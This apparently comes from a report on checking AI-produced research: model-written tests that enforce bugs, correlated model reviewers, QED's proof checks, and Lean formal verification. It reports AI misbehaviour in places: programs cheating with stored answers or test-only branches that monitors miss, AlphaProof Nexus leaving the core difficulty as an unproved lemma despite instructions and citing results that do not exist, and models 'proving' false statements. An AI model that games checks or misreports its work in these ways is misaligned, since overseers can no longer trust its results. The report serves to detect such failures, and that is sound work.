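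Near misses make especially good probes. In Knuth's cycle problem, a scorer that accepts any of the 16 rules that first fail at m = 7 is testing too few values of m. Claude's failed candidate from exploration 27 would show whether the scorer checks for conflicts between the cycles as well as the length of each cycle. Probes reveal only the weaknesses someone thought to test for, so an unexpectedly high score still needs investigation. If a theorem limits how good an answer can be, the scorer should stop the run when a candidate exceeds the limit.

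Someone should also read the winning solution before believing its score. If the answer is an object, such as a Hadamard matrix, it is enough to recheck the object without using the program that found it. If the answer is a program, the reader should look for stored answers, branches that apply only to test inputs, and code that accesses the clock or files it does not need. Models can help, but in Zhong and colleagues' study, model monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programs and only 42% to 65% on large projects. A person therefore needs to read the code behind any result that matters, even if a monitor has found nothing wrong.

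## Tests and reviews that the model produced itself

Many research questions have no scorer written by people, so a model working on one often writes its own tests, or a second call to the model judges whether the answer is correct. Self-validation means approving a model's output based on tests, data or reviews that the same model produced. It can fail even when the model isn't gaming the check. If the model has misunderstood the problem, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the answer and the check, so a wrong answer passes.

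### A wrong function that passes every test

Suppose a specification asks for a function that counts the ways to write a whole number n as a sum of different positive whole numbers, ignoring order. For n = 4 there are two ways, 4 and 3 + 1. A model overlooks the word "different" and writes this:

```
def count(n):
    ways = [1] + [0] * n
    for part in range(1, n + 1):
        for total in range(part, n + 1):
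            ways[total] += ways[total - part]
    return ways[n]
```

The inner loop runs upwards, so the program can use the same number more than once. For n = 4 it also counts 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, and returns 5. The model then writes tests, and gets the expected values by running the function or by reasoning from the same mistaken idea.

| n | Correct count | Function returns | Expected value in the model's test | Test result |
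|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | Pass |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 7 | Pass |
| 6 | 4 | 11 | 11 | Pass |

More tests of this kind would also pass, but someone who listed the sums for n = 4 by hand would find the error in under a minute.

When a model writes a faulty test, the mistake is usually in the expected output. *Nexus* (2025) examined the faulty tests that a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, wrote from descriptions of programming problems. In about 80% or more of them, the input was reasonable but the expected output was wrong.

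### How often model-written tests accept wrong code

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) took 145 past changes to three Python libraries and inserted small faults into them, one at a time. They showed each faulty version to Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked for a test of the changed lines. They then ran the test on both the faulty and the correct code.

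| On the faulty code | On the correct code | What the test does | Share of tests, by library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the fault | 8% to 17% |
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2% to 5% |
| Passes | Passes | Cannot tell the two apart | 41% to 70% |
| Fails | Fails | Is itself wrong | 16% to 37% |

The rows in which the faulty code passes add up to between 58% and 81% of the tests. Tests that required the fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed it. In one case, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function ended in an error, and the model's test required that error.

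These rates probably overstate the problem for a typical bug. The researchers kept only faults that the libraries' existing tests had missed, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. The model also had up to six turns to make its test pass on the faulty code. Test-generation tools commonly work this way and discard any test that still fails, so in normal use such a tool would have discarded every test that revealed a fault. An agent also hides the fault when it changes a failing test's expected value to make the test pass.

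Charoosaei and colleagues also followed the fault-enforcing tests through later changes to the libraries, and 83% to 91% still enforced their fault at the end. Anyone who fixed one of these faults would have seen a test fail and might have concluded that the fix was wrong.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, tested 11 models from 2025 on real programming mistakes in 318 methods (small units of code) from Java projects. When a model saw the buggy code, 3.8% of its tests asserted the buggy behavior as correct, compared with 0.5% when it saw the repaired code. Seeing the buggy code also reduced the share of tests that caught the bug from 8.5% to 3.0%. On average, a model shown the buggy code wrote a test that caught the bug for only 45 of the 318 methods.

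A stronger model may not avoid this problem. The models that wrote the most bug-catching tests when given repaired code also wrote the most misleading tests when given buggy code, perhaps because they followed the code more closely.

Neither study covers the exact situation in the worked example, where the same model makes the mistake and then writes the tests. The faults came from a mechanical procedure in one study and from people in the other. A model's own mistakes may be harder for it to catch, since it has already missed them once.

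### Tests that can disagree with the code

The most direct remedy is to decide on the tests' expected values before writing the code, so that they can't be copied from it. Zhao and colleagues tried something similar. They had the model describe in words what a method was supposed to do, then write tests from the description without seeing the code.

| What the model saw when writing tests | Methods whose bug a test caught | Methods whose bug a test asserted |
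|---|---|---|
| The buggy code | 45 | 62 |
| The buggy code and the description | 52 | 61 |
| The description | 73 | 48 |
| Neither | 55 | 29 |

Adding the description helped only a little when the model could still see the code. When the model had neither the description nor the buggy code, it caught more bugs than when it could read the buggy code. It still had the method's name, its inputs and the surrounding code.

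One of the bugs was in a method that checks whether two texts have the same contents. It wrongly returned "no" for matching texts that the program stored in different ways. A model that saw the code wrote a test that required this wrong result, while a model that saw only the description wrote a test that required "yes" and so exposed the bug.

These descriptions came from the buggy code, so some of them repeated the bug. A specification that people wrote beforehand doesn't pick up bugs from the code in this way. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, gave five models plain-language requirements for ten real bugs, without the code. The models' expected results agreed more with the requirements than with the existing program, though accuracy varied widely between bugs and models. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also reports that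 tests based on a written specification find more faults, but a person still needs to check the expected values.

In the worked example, writing the tests first would help only if the model accounted for the word "different" on its second reading. A person should therefore work out a few expected values by hand or take them from a published table of the sequence.

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects errors in a program. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus, and counts how many copies fail at least one test. If few do, the tests are too loose. SciPy's own tests caught 59% of such changes, Qiskit's caught 54% and pandas' caught 16%.

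The figure can be high even when the expected values are wrong. In the worked example, one possible change makes the inner loop run downwards, so that the program uses each number at most once, as the specification requires. The model's tests for 4, 5 and 6 would all fail on this corrected program, and the tool would count the correction as a caught fault.

A test can also check a general property that must hold for every input, so that nobody has to supply an expected value for each one. Leonhard Euler proved that the number of ways to write n as a sum of different numbers equals the number of ways to write it as a sum of odd numbers. For n = 4, the odd sums are 3 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. A short program can compare the two counts for every n up to 1,000, and the model's function fails at n = 2. A poorly chosen property can miss the error. For example, testing that the count never falls as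 n grows would find nothing, because this is true of both the right function and the wrong one.

A second implementation, written by a different method, can also expose a mistake. For small n, a program could list every set of different numbers and count the sets that add up to n. If its answers match the first program's, the match is good evidence only if the two programs were unlikely to be wrong in the same way. I found no direct measurement for research code, but

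In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications, either twice in one formal language or once in each of two deliberately different ones. When both translations were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning in 25.2% of same-language pairs and 21.9% of cross-language pairs on one set of tasks, and in 10.1% and 5.7% on another. Using different languages made shared misreadings less common but did not eliminate them. It is safer to have another person or a different model write the second program from the specification alone.

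### Model reviewers and shared errors

A proof in prose can't be tested against expected values, so a model usually reviews it instead. The reviewer's approval adds little evidence that the proof is correct if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the proof.

In An and colleagues' earliest attempts at building QED, one model wrote the proof and a separate call to the same model checked it. The two calls shared no text, but the checker often missed subtle flaws. A fresh call removes one source of bias, because a model that can still see its own reasoning is inclined to accept it. But a fresh call still uses the same weights and has the same gaps in knowledge, so the model reviews in the study by Jenne and colleagues were not an independent check.

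Having a different model check the work helps, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened substantially more often with models from the same developer and with models that were individually more accurate. The mistakes that models still make seem to become more alike as the models improve.

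*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study on medical images, compares how often models accept their own errors with how often they accept other models' errors. Several models answer the same questions, and every model then judges all the wrong answers without knowing which model wrote them. The comparison adjusts for how lenient each reviewer is and how convincing each solver's errors are. The same design could be used with any set of reviewers.

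It may also help to tell the reviewer to refute the claim. For *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 propose results in economic theory while OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them. The pair caught three of its own false claims. In the same comparison, a model working alone produced the most polished-looking document, which had received the least checking. One person ran this comparison on one problem, so it shows only that such effects can occur.

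Model reviewers also disagree with experts more than experts disagree with each other. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The experts were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

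Using a cheap model as a reviewer is particularly risky. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models better at solving problems also tend to judge solutions more accurately. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tried several cheaper models as judges of proofs and rejected them because they were too inaccurate or favored certain models' work.

### How QED checks a proof

QED's reviewers see the problem and the finished proof, but not the reasoning or the earlier attempts behind it. The check has six phases.

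| Phase | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| 1 | The proof addresses the problem exactly as stated |
| 2 | It covers every part and contains a real argument, not a sketch |
| 3 | Each cited result exists, says what the proof claims and applies here |
| 4 | The intermediate goals fit together, with no circles and none left open |
| 5 | The proof obeys any extra rules that experts have supplied |
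| 6 | Every step is logically and mathematically correct |

Phases 1 to 5 examine the proof's structure, and phase 6 runs only if the proof passes all five. An and colleagues split the work because a single reviewer that checked everything at once kept missing critical faults. In phase 6, the reviewer goes through the assertions one at a time. For each one, it records the claim, the justification and what the claim depends on, and marks the assertion as pass, fail or uncertain. A final agent reads these reports, but not the proof, and decides whether to accept the proof or continue.

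The prover must mark the steps that are both new and difficult and write them out in full, without words such as "clearly". When the researchers removed this requirement on two probability problems, the prover worked out the easier half of the argument and only sketched the harder half.

With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, QED accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. GPT-5.5 had also written the proofs, so using the same model for both tasks led to no false approvals here. The structured checks may be the reason, or GPT-5.5 may be a better reviewer than the models in the early attempts. An and colleagues did not run the old design on the same candidates, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

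Seventeen successes are also a small sample. If a share e of the proofs that QED accepts are wrong, the chance that 17 accepted proofs are all correct is (1 − e)¹⁷. This falls to 5% when e is about 16%, so at 95% confidence, as many as one in six accepted proofs could be wrong. The calculation assumes that the 17 are independent, which they probably aren't, because QED's successful runs include ten statements from one project on fluid dynamics. An and colleagues don't report any expert check of the 197 rejected candidates, so the number of correct proofs among them is unknown.

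In another QED project, which used Claude Opus 4.6, the system accepted a solution in the first round. Experts then found that it was a degenerate case, which the conditions they had set in the problem statement were too weak to exclude.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) measured what step-by-step checking adds, using 21 expert-judged proofs of First Proof problems. A model that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The two it missed presented false mathematics in an orderly, plausible form. Sun's agent instead had to rewrite every step in finer detail and account for each outside result. It left a step open if it could not do this, and accepted a proof only when no step was open.

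The agent rejected all 10 invalid proofs but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. In one of these three, specialists would take for granted that a certain group is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. The agent missed this convention and did not treat the group as linear.

### How many accepted proofs are right

A reviewer's error rates do not by themselves determine how far to trust its approval. The answer also depends on how many of the candidates were correct to begin with. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, s the share of correct candidates that the reviewer accepts, and f the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Then

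precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Take p = 2%, s = 80% and f = 5%. Out of 10,000 candidates, 200 are correct and the reviewer accepts 160 of them. It also accepts 490 of the 9,800 wrong ones. Only 160 of the 650 accepted candidates are correct, a precision of about 25%, even though the reviewer rejects 95% of wrong proofs. With s still at 80%, other values give these precisions:

| Share of candidates that are correct | f = 20% | f = 5% | f = 1% |
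|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 25% | 62% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 90% |
| 30% | 63% | 87% | 97% |

In the study of 700 Erdős problems, 31.5% of the accepted answers that experts could grade were technically correct. This is close to the 25% in the example, but p and f were different. At least 63 of the 700 answers were correct, so p was at least 9%. The reviewer accepted 137 of at most 637 wrong answers, so f was above 20%.

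QED did far better, with 17 out of 17, and several differences may explain why. The Erdős reviewer was a first filter and let through 30% of the answers, while QED's stricter check accepted 8%. Many of QED's candidates had also been revised to address a reviewer's earlier objections, and QED used a newer model.

QED's record may not carry over to harder problems. If nearly all of the 197 candidates it rejected were wrong, it probably accepts less than 1.5% of wrong candidates. But suppose it accepts 1.5% of wrong candidates and 80% of correct ones, and only 1% of the candidates in some harder set are correct. Then about 35% of the candidates it accepts would be correct.

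The formula also shows that a second review helps less when the reviewers share errors. In the example with 10,000 candidates, suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates, but independent errors, reads the 650 that the first one accepted. It would keep about 128 correct candidates and 25 wrong ones, which raises the precision to 84%. Now suppose the second reviewer is another call to the same model and accepts 60% of the wrong candidates that the first one accepted. Then 294 wrong candidates remain, and even if it keeps all 160 correct ones, the precision is only 35%.

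### Proofs of false statements

In an extreme failure of self-checking, a model confidently presents a proof of a false statement. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested for this with 501 problems based on competitions held in 2025. A model altered each problem into a plausible but false statement, and an expert reviewed the result. For example, a theorem that a certain kind of polynomial must have a nonreal root became the claim that all its roots are real.

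GPT-5, the best of the eleven models tested, "proved" the false statement 28.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70.1% of the time. On problems that called for a full proof, GPT-5's rate was 38.4%. It was 20.8% when GPT-5 could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it could not, as is usually the case with an open problem.

The wording of the request had a large effect. When the researchers asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to disprove the same false statements, it tried to do so 97.7% of the time. They also edited some conversations so that the false theorem seemed to be the model's own. This barely affected GPT-5 but raised the rate of false proofs by up to 15.6 percentage points in weaker models. Letting a model pick the best of its own four answers helped only partly, because it often chose a false proof over an honest answer.

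The best models have since improved a great deal. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test based on claims that recent research papers have refuted. On the August 2026 version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses, and none claimed a proof. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said it could not prove the statement in the other 91.

Other current models are less reliable. A response earns three points for recognizing that the statement the model was asked to prove is false, two for admitting that it has no complete proof, one for proving a different statement without saying so, and none for claiming to have proved the original. A model that always admitted it had no proof would score 66.7%. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2%, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 39.8%. A model that never claims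 to prove a false statement can still make mistakes when proving a true one.

A false problem statement can also mislead reviewers. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests model judges and is unrelated to the QED system, judges gave credit for invented proofs of a false statement in algebra, though human graders had given these proofs zero. On another problem, half of the statement was false, and some solvers correctly gave a counterexample. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview took off a tenth of the marks for this, on the grounds that the intended answer was probably a proof. Reviewers should therefore be told that the statement may be false.

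### Using a reviewer as a filter

Model reviewers are easiest to justify when people will read whatever they accept. In the example with p = 2%, the reviewer cuts 10,000 candidates to 650 and raises the share of correct ones from 2% to 25%. It also rejects 40 of the 200 correct candidates. For a filter, s matters most, because nobody will see a correct proof that the reviewer has rejected. Experts can read a random sample of the rejected candidates to estimate how many of them are correct.

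Someone can treat the approval as a verdict only if they know that f is very small. QED's 17 confirmed proofs are the best evidence that a model reviewer can reach this standard. They don't show that reviewers can reach it on other problems, where fewer candidates may be correct, or with other models. Human reviewers also make mistakes, but theirs are less likely to match the solver's. An important result should therefore also pass an independent check, such as an exact scorer, a proof assistant or an expert.

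Narrow questions are an exception. Dekoninck and colleagues use a model to decide whether a final answer matches a known one, which does not require the model to follow a proof. Its decisions were correct for 99.65% of past responses.

Anyone who relies on a reviewer can estimate its error rates beforehand, much as mutation testing measures a set of tests. They can take correct proofs from the same field, damage some of them by deleting a case or swapping two quantifiers, and mix them with undamaged ones. The share of damaged proofs that the reviewer accepts estimates f, and the share of undamaged ones it accepts estimates s. The sample has to be fairly large, because if the reviewer accepts 2 of 40 damaged proofs, f could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the errors a model makes on its own, so the set should include proofs from the same solver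 that experts have already rejected as wrong.

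## Checking a proof by machine

A proof assistant checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules, instead of relying on a model reviewer's judgment. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls Lean the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Lean for their machine-checked results.

### A small proof in Lean

This file defines "even" and proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

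```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

theorem even_add (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines n as even if there is some k with n = k + k. The statement that follows assumes that m and n are even and concludes that m + n is even. Everything after the first `by` is the proof. It takes numbers a and b with m = a + a and n = b + b, then uses a + b as the number that gives m + n when doubled. The command `omega`, a built-in procedure for whole-number arithmetic, confirms the equation.

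Commands like `omega` are complicated programs and may have bugs, but Lean does not depend on them being right. They produce a complete proof in a much more basic language, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof against the statement. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. It suits language models well because the kernel's check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how.

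### What Lean takes on trust

The kernel can't tell what the author meant. Lean would also accept each of these versions of the file:

| Change to the file | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The definition says ∃ k, n = k | Every number counts as even, and the same proof still works |
| The theorem also assumes that m = n | The result covers only a number added to itself |
| The word `sorry` replaces the proof | Lean prints a warning, but the file proves nothing |
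| An added axiom says that every number is even, and the proof cites it | The axiom is false, so it can be used to prove anything |

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and `sorry` marks an unfinished step. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and also reveals a `sorry` elsewhere in the code. Three axioms, including the axiom of choice, are standard, and Adamczewski used a checker that rejects any others. The checker also compares the definitions with those in the original problem, because a model could otherwise make the conjecture trivial by redefining a term.

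No command detects a wrong definition or an unwanted assumption, so a person has to check for those by reading. The Xena Project therefore first checks whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper, and then whether the code compiles. Compiling can be difficult too. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London to examine 13 million lines of Lean, his computer ran out of memory. He could not confirm that the code compiled until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

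The other two questions are which axioms the proof uses and whether a second kernel also accepts it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a website's check of its own 26 Lean files against all four questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and 13 statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files proved.

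A second kernel is useful because the first may have a bug. In August 2026, Lean's developers dealt with soundness bugs, which could let the kernel accept an invalid proof. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one under close supervision and proved that it is consistent, assuming set theory is. The official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular, but several separately written programs would now have to miss an error for it to go undetected.

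### Writing Lean by trial and error

Lean is well suited to the search loops described earlier because its error messages show where a proof fails. Suppose a model writes `a` instead of `a + b` in the last line of the example. Lean reports that `omega` could not prove the equation, which is now m + n = a + a. The model uses the message to correct the line, then compiles the file again.

For a harder theorem, the model first writes an outline. It states several smaller results, called lemmas, puts `sorry` in place of their proofs, and checks that the theorem would follow from them. It then tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof. If a lemma is too hard, the model can split it into smaller ones.

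Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues at Google DeepMind built two main versions of this loop under the name AlphaProof Nexus (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, 2026). In the basic version, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately. Each copy edits its file, compiles it after every turn and reads the errors. If a session ends with any `sorry` left, the model adds a comment to the file about what it learned, and the next session starts from that file.

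The full version adds a shared archive of partial proofs and AlphaProof, a specialized prover that can attempt individual lemmas. Lean doesn't score partial proofs, so a cheaper model compares them with each other and ranks them by how plausible, clear and new they seem.

Checking a proof takes up little of the total running time. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service for Lean proofs in which the model's writing takes 86% of the running time and Lean takes 9%.

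In its failed attempts, AlphaProof Nexus often put the whole difficulty of a problem into a single lemma, which was the problem slightly reworded, and left that lemma as `sorry`. It did this even when told not to. It also left lemmas unproved, claiming they were established results, but the researchers found that these results did not exist. A reader could easily have missed either fault in a prose proof, but in Lean the `sorry` stays in the file until the model proves the lemma.

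### Nine Erdős problems out of 353

In the large test that Tsoukalas and colleagues published in May 2026, the full version attempted all 353 open Erdős problems with statements in the public Lean collection described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026). It solved nine, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years.

The count of nine includes two parts of problem 12 and two parts of problem 741. Two others are variants of listed problems, one of which Erdős never posed. Including failed attempts also raises the cost per solution. If every attempt had cost $300, each of the nine solutions would have cost about $12,000.

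The basic version later solved all nine too, but cost more on the hardest ones. The researchers tried it only on problems that the full version had already solved, so the result doesn't show how many of the 353 it would have solved by itself. Neither version succeeds on every attempt. *h1* (2026) reports that the full version had an average success rate of about 72% per attempt on six of these problems. The newer prover in that paper averaged about 69%, but it failed every attempt at problem 125 because Lean ran out of time checking the proofs.

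In the earlier study of 700 Erdős problems, experts rejected 137 prose answers because the mathematics was wrong. Here Lean checked the mathematics, so the experts only had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original conjecture.

The same system proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database that anyone can propose additions to.

### OEIS Open

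Adamczewski reused those 492 conjectures in August 2026 for a benchmark called OEIS Open, which tests general-purpose models. A model can either prove or disprove a conjecture, using a command line, a text editor and a tool that shows how much time and money the model has left.

With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 9%. On a random sample of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200, the rates ranged from 29% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 44% for Claude Fable 5. A tenfold increase in spending raised the rate by roughly ten percentage points.

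One of the conjectures is that when 1², 2², ..., n² are each divided by n, the remainders never add up to more than (n² − 1)/2. For n = 7, the remainders are 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 14, below the limit of 24. Claude Fable 5 proved the conjecture for every n at a cost of $86.

Adamczewski takes the scores as evidence that simple tools are enough. Giving the models 476,000 mathematics papers to search did not help, and neither did a more elaborate harness. But the comparison with AlphaProof Nexus changes the models as well as the tools. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two to three months after the model AlphaProof Nexus used, so better models may explain much of the gap in scores.

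These conjectures are also easier targets than Erdős's problems. The one about remainders dates only from 2025. Zhi-Wei Sun alone proposed 37% of the set, and for 47% the OEIS entry lists no references. Tsoukalas and colleagues had people review the 44 statements their system proved, but nobody has reviewed all of the larger number that models have since resolved. A mistranslated conjecture is often easier to settle than the original, so mistranslations are probably more common among the solved conjectures than in the full set.

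### When the formal statement is wrong

Erdős problem 125 shows how a correct Lean proof can fail to answer the question asked. The problem concerns the sums of two whole numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. It asks whether these sums have positive density, which roughly means that they make up a nonzero share of all whole numbers.

The share of whole numbers that belong to a set may never settle on one value. Numbers that start with the digit 1 make up 11% of the numbers up to 999 but 56% of those up to 1,999, and the share keeps rising and falling forever. AlphaProof Nexus first found a proof that used natural density, which exists only if the share settles. The researchers then changed the problem to use lower density, the level that the share keeps falling back towards, and the system proved that the lower density of the set in the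 problem is zero.

A similar mismatch arose with a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The problem is whether two collections of functions are the same. The system solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The system couldn't solve that version directly. Numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample, and the system proved it correct.

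In 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, on a Lean statement of Erdős problem 124. The statement included an unintended extra assumption, which made the stated theorem weaker than the problem. Aristotle's proof never used the assumption, so the result held without it. Anyone can check this in Lean by deleting the assumption and compiling the file again.

Volunteers and staff have corrected 291 faulty statements in the Formal Conjectures collection. At least 83% of the errors came from the translation into Lean, where the original problem was accurate and clearly worded. Several precautions help:

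- Add small tests for each definition. In the example about even numbers, a test that 3 is not even would have exposed the faulty definition. AlphaProof Nexus had to prove that each OEIS definition gave the right first few terms before it could attempt the conjecture.
- Run a prover on the statement and on its negation. A surprisingly easy proof of either usually means that the statement is wrong.
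- Settle the statement before anyone has a proof. OpenAI's Lean proof on the Navier-Stokes equations used the statement already in Formal Conjectures, with only technical changes.

Some statements are too long for anyone to check quickly. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the unsolved Clay problems, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib, Lean's main library, does not yet have.

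The formal statement can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. Fewer than half of the papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code. The Xena Project found that in about 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the file covered the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

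### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

Even if the statements match, Lean checks only the proof in the code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version of the argument. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so Lean accepted the theorem although the submitted argument was wrong.

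They found a milder mismatch in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the corresponding Lean result needs five, making the Lean version weaker. They argue that Lean has confirmed the theorem, but a referee still needs to check the paper's own lemmas, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse one. They do not claim that the paper is wrong.

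They also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. A mathematician can still compare a particular statement with its Lean version.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows how machine checking and human reading can work together. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. Each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a particular value. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, the number of steps must grow exponentially with n, because there is a fixed c above zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

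OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time is roughly 2 to the power n × (log log n)/√(log n), leaving out constants. The fraction that multiplies n eventually falls below any positive constant c, but it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴ and reaches 0.06 only when n is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

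OpenAI released a Lean proof with the paper. It establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper's, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider read the Lean statement the next day and found that it correctly expressed the intended result. That settled whether the hypothesis was false, although the paper's exact bound still depended on the written proof. Two days after the announcement, Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it was safe to consider the hypothesis "toast", though he had not checked the proof himself.

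Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler version of the proof, and Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the argument. OpenAI arranged for three complexity theorists, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999, to verify and study the result. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an even simpler refutation.

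### Translating existing mathematics

Automatic formalization, in which a model translates ordinary mathematics into Lean, improved abruptly in 2026. In May, Meta released Lean versions of 26 textbooks, which Quanta Magazine describes as "riddled with errors". In September, a group of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. By November, Anthropic could do the same in 30 hours.

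The company Axiom Math then formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. In the process it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. The statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that AI wrote, and the Xena Project knows of nobody who has carefully checked all of them. It considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so if a wrong definition left one of these groups off, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. This reasoning is good but incomplete, because a definition that let too many groups onto the list would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

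Mathematicians can now check their own proofs by machine. Taylor gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading model can follow to verify a paper in Lean. An author is also well placed to judge whether the formal statement matches the paper's intended claim.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalization but are worried by calls to do it as fast as possible. They warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Later work will build on the libraries of formalized mathematics, so much of it could depend on a poor definition before anyone notices.

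### Whether experts are still needed

Quanta Magazine says formal proof aims to remove "expertise and persuasion from the picture". The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) argues for this aim. No researcher can personally verify every result they rely on, so mathematics has long depended on trust in authors and referees. Lean largely removes the need for that trust when checking a proof's logic. Once several kernels have accepted a proof, an expert has little reason to look for an invalid step in it.

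Tsoukalas and colleagues, quoted in The Decoder, propose using formal verification to decide "which proofs merit human review". Experts still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem and that the theorem is new, because the kernel checks neither. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced Lean-checked proofs of several Erdős problems. Liu notes that one of them, number 397, had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

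Understanding a proof also takes separate work. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, called such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts would have to turn into scientific understanding. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch expects people to read, repair and rewrite the proofs eventually, but says it will take time.

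## Having experts read the proof

Specialists still have to read any proof that nobody has translated into Lean. The best evidence about what they find comes from First Proof, whose organizers collect research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. A model can't look up the solutions, and the organizers know that each problem has one. They ran three batches of ten problems in 2026.

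### Three batches of First Proof

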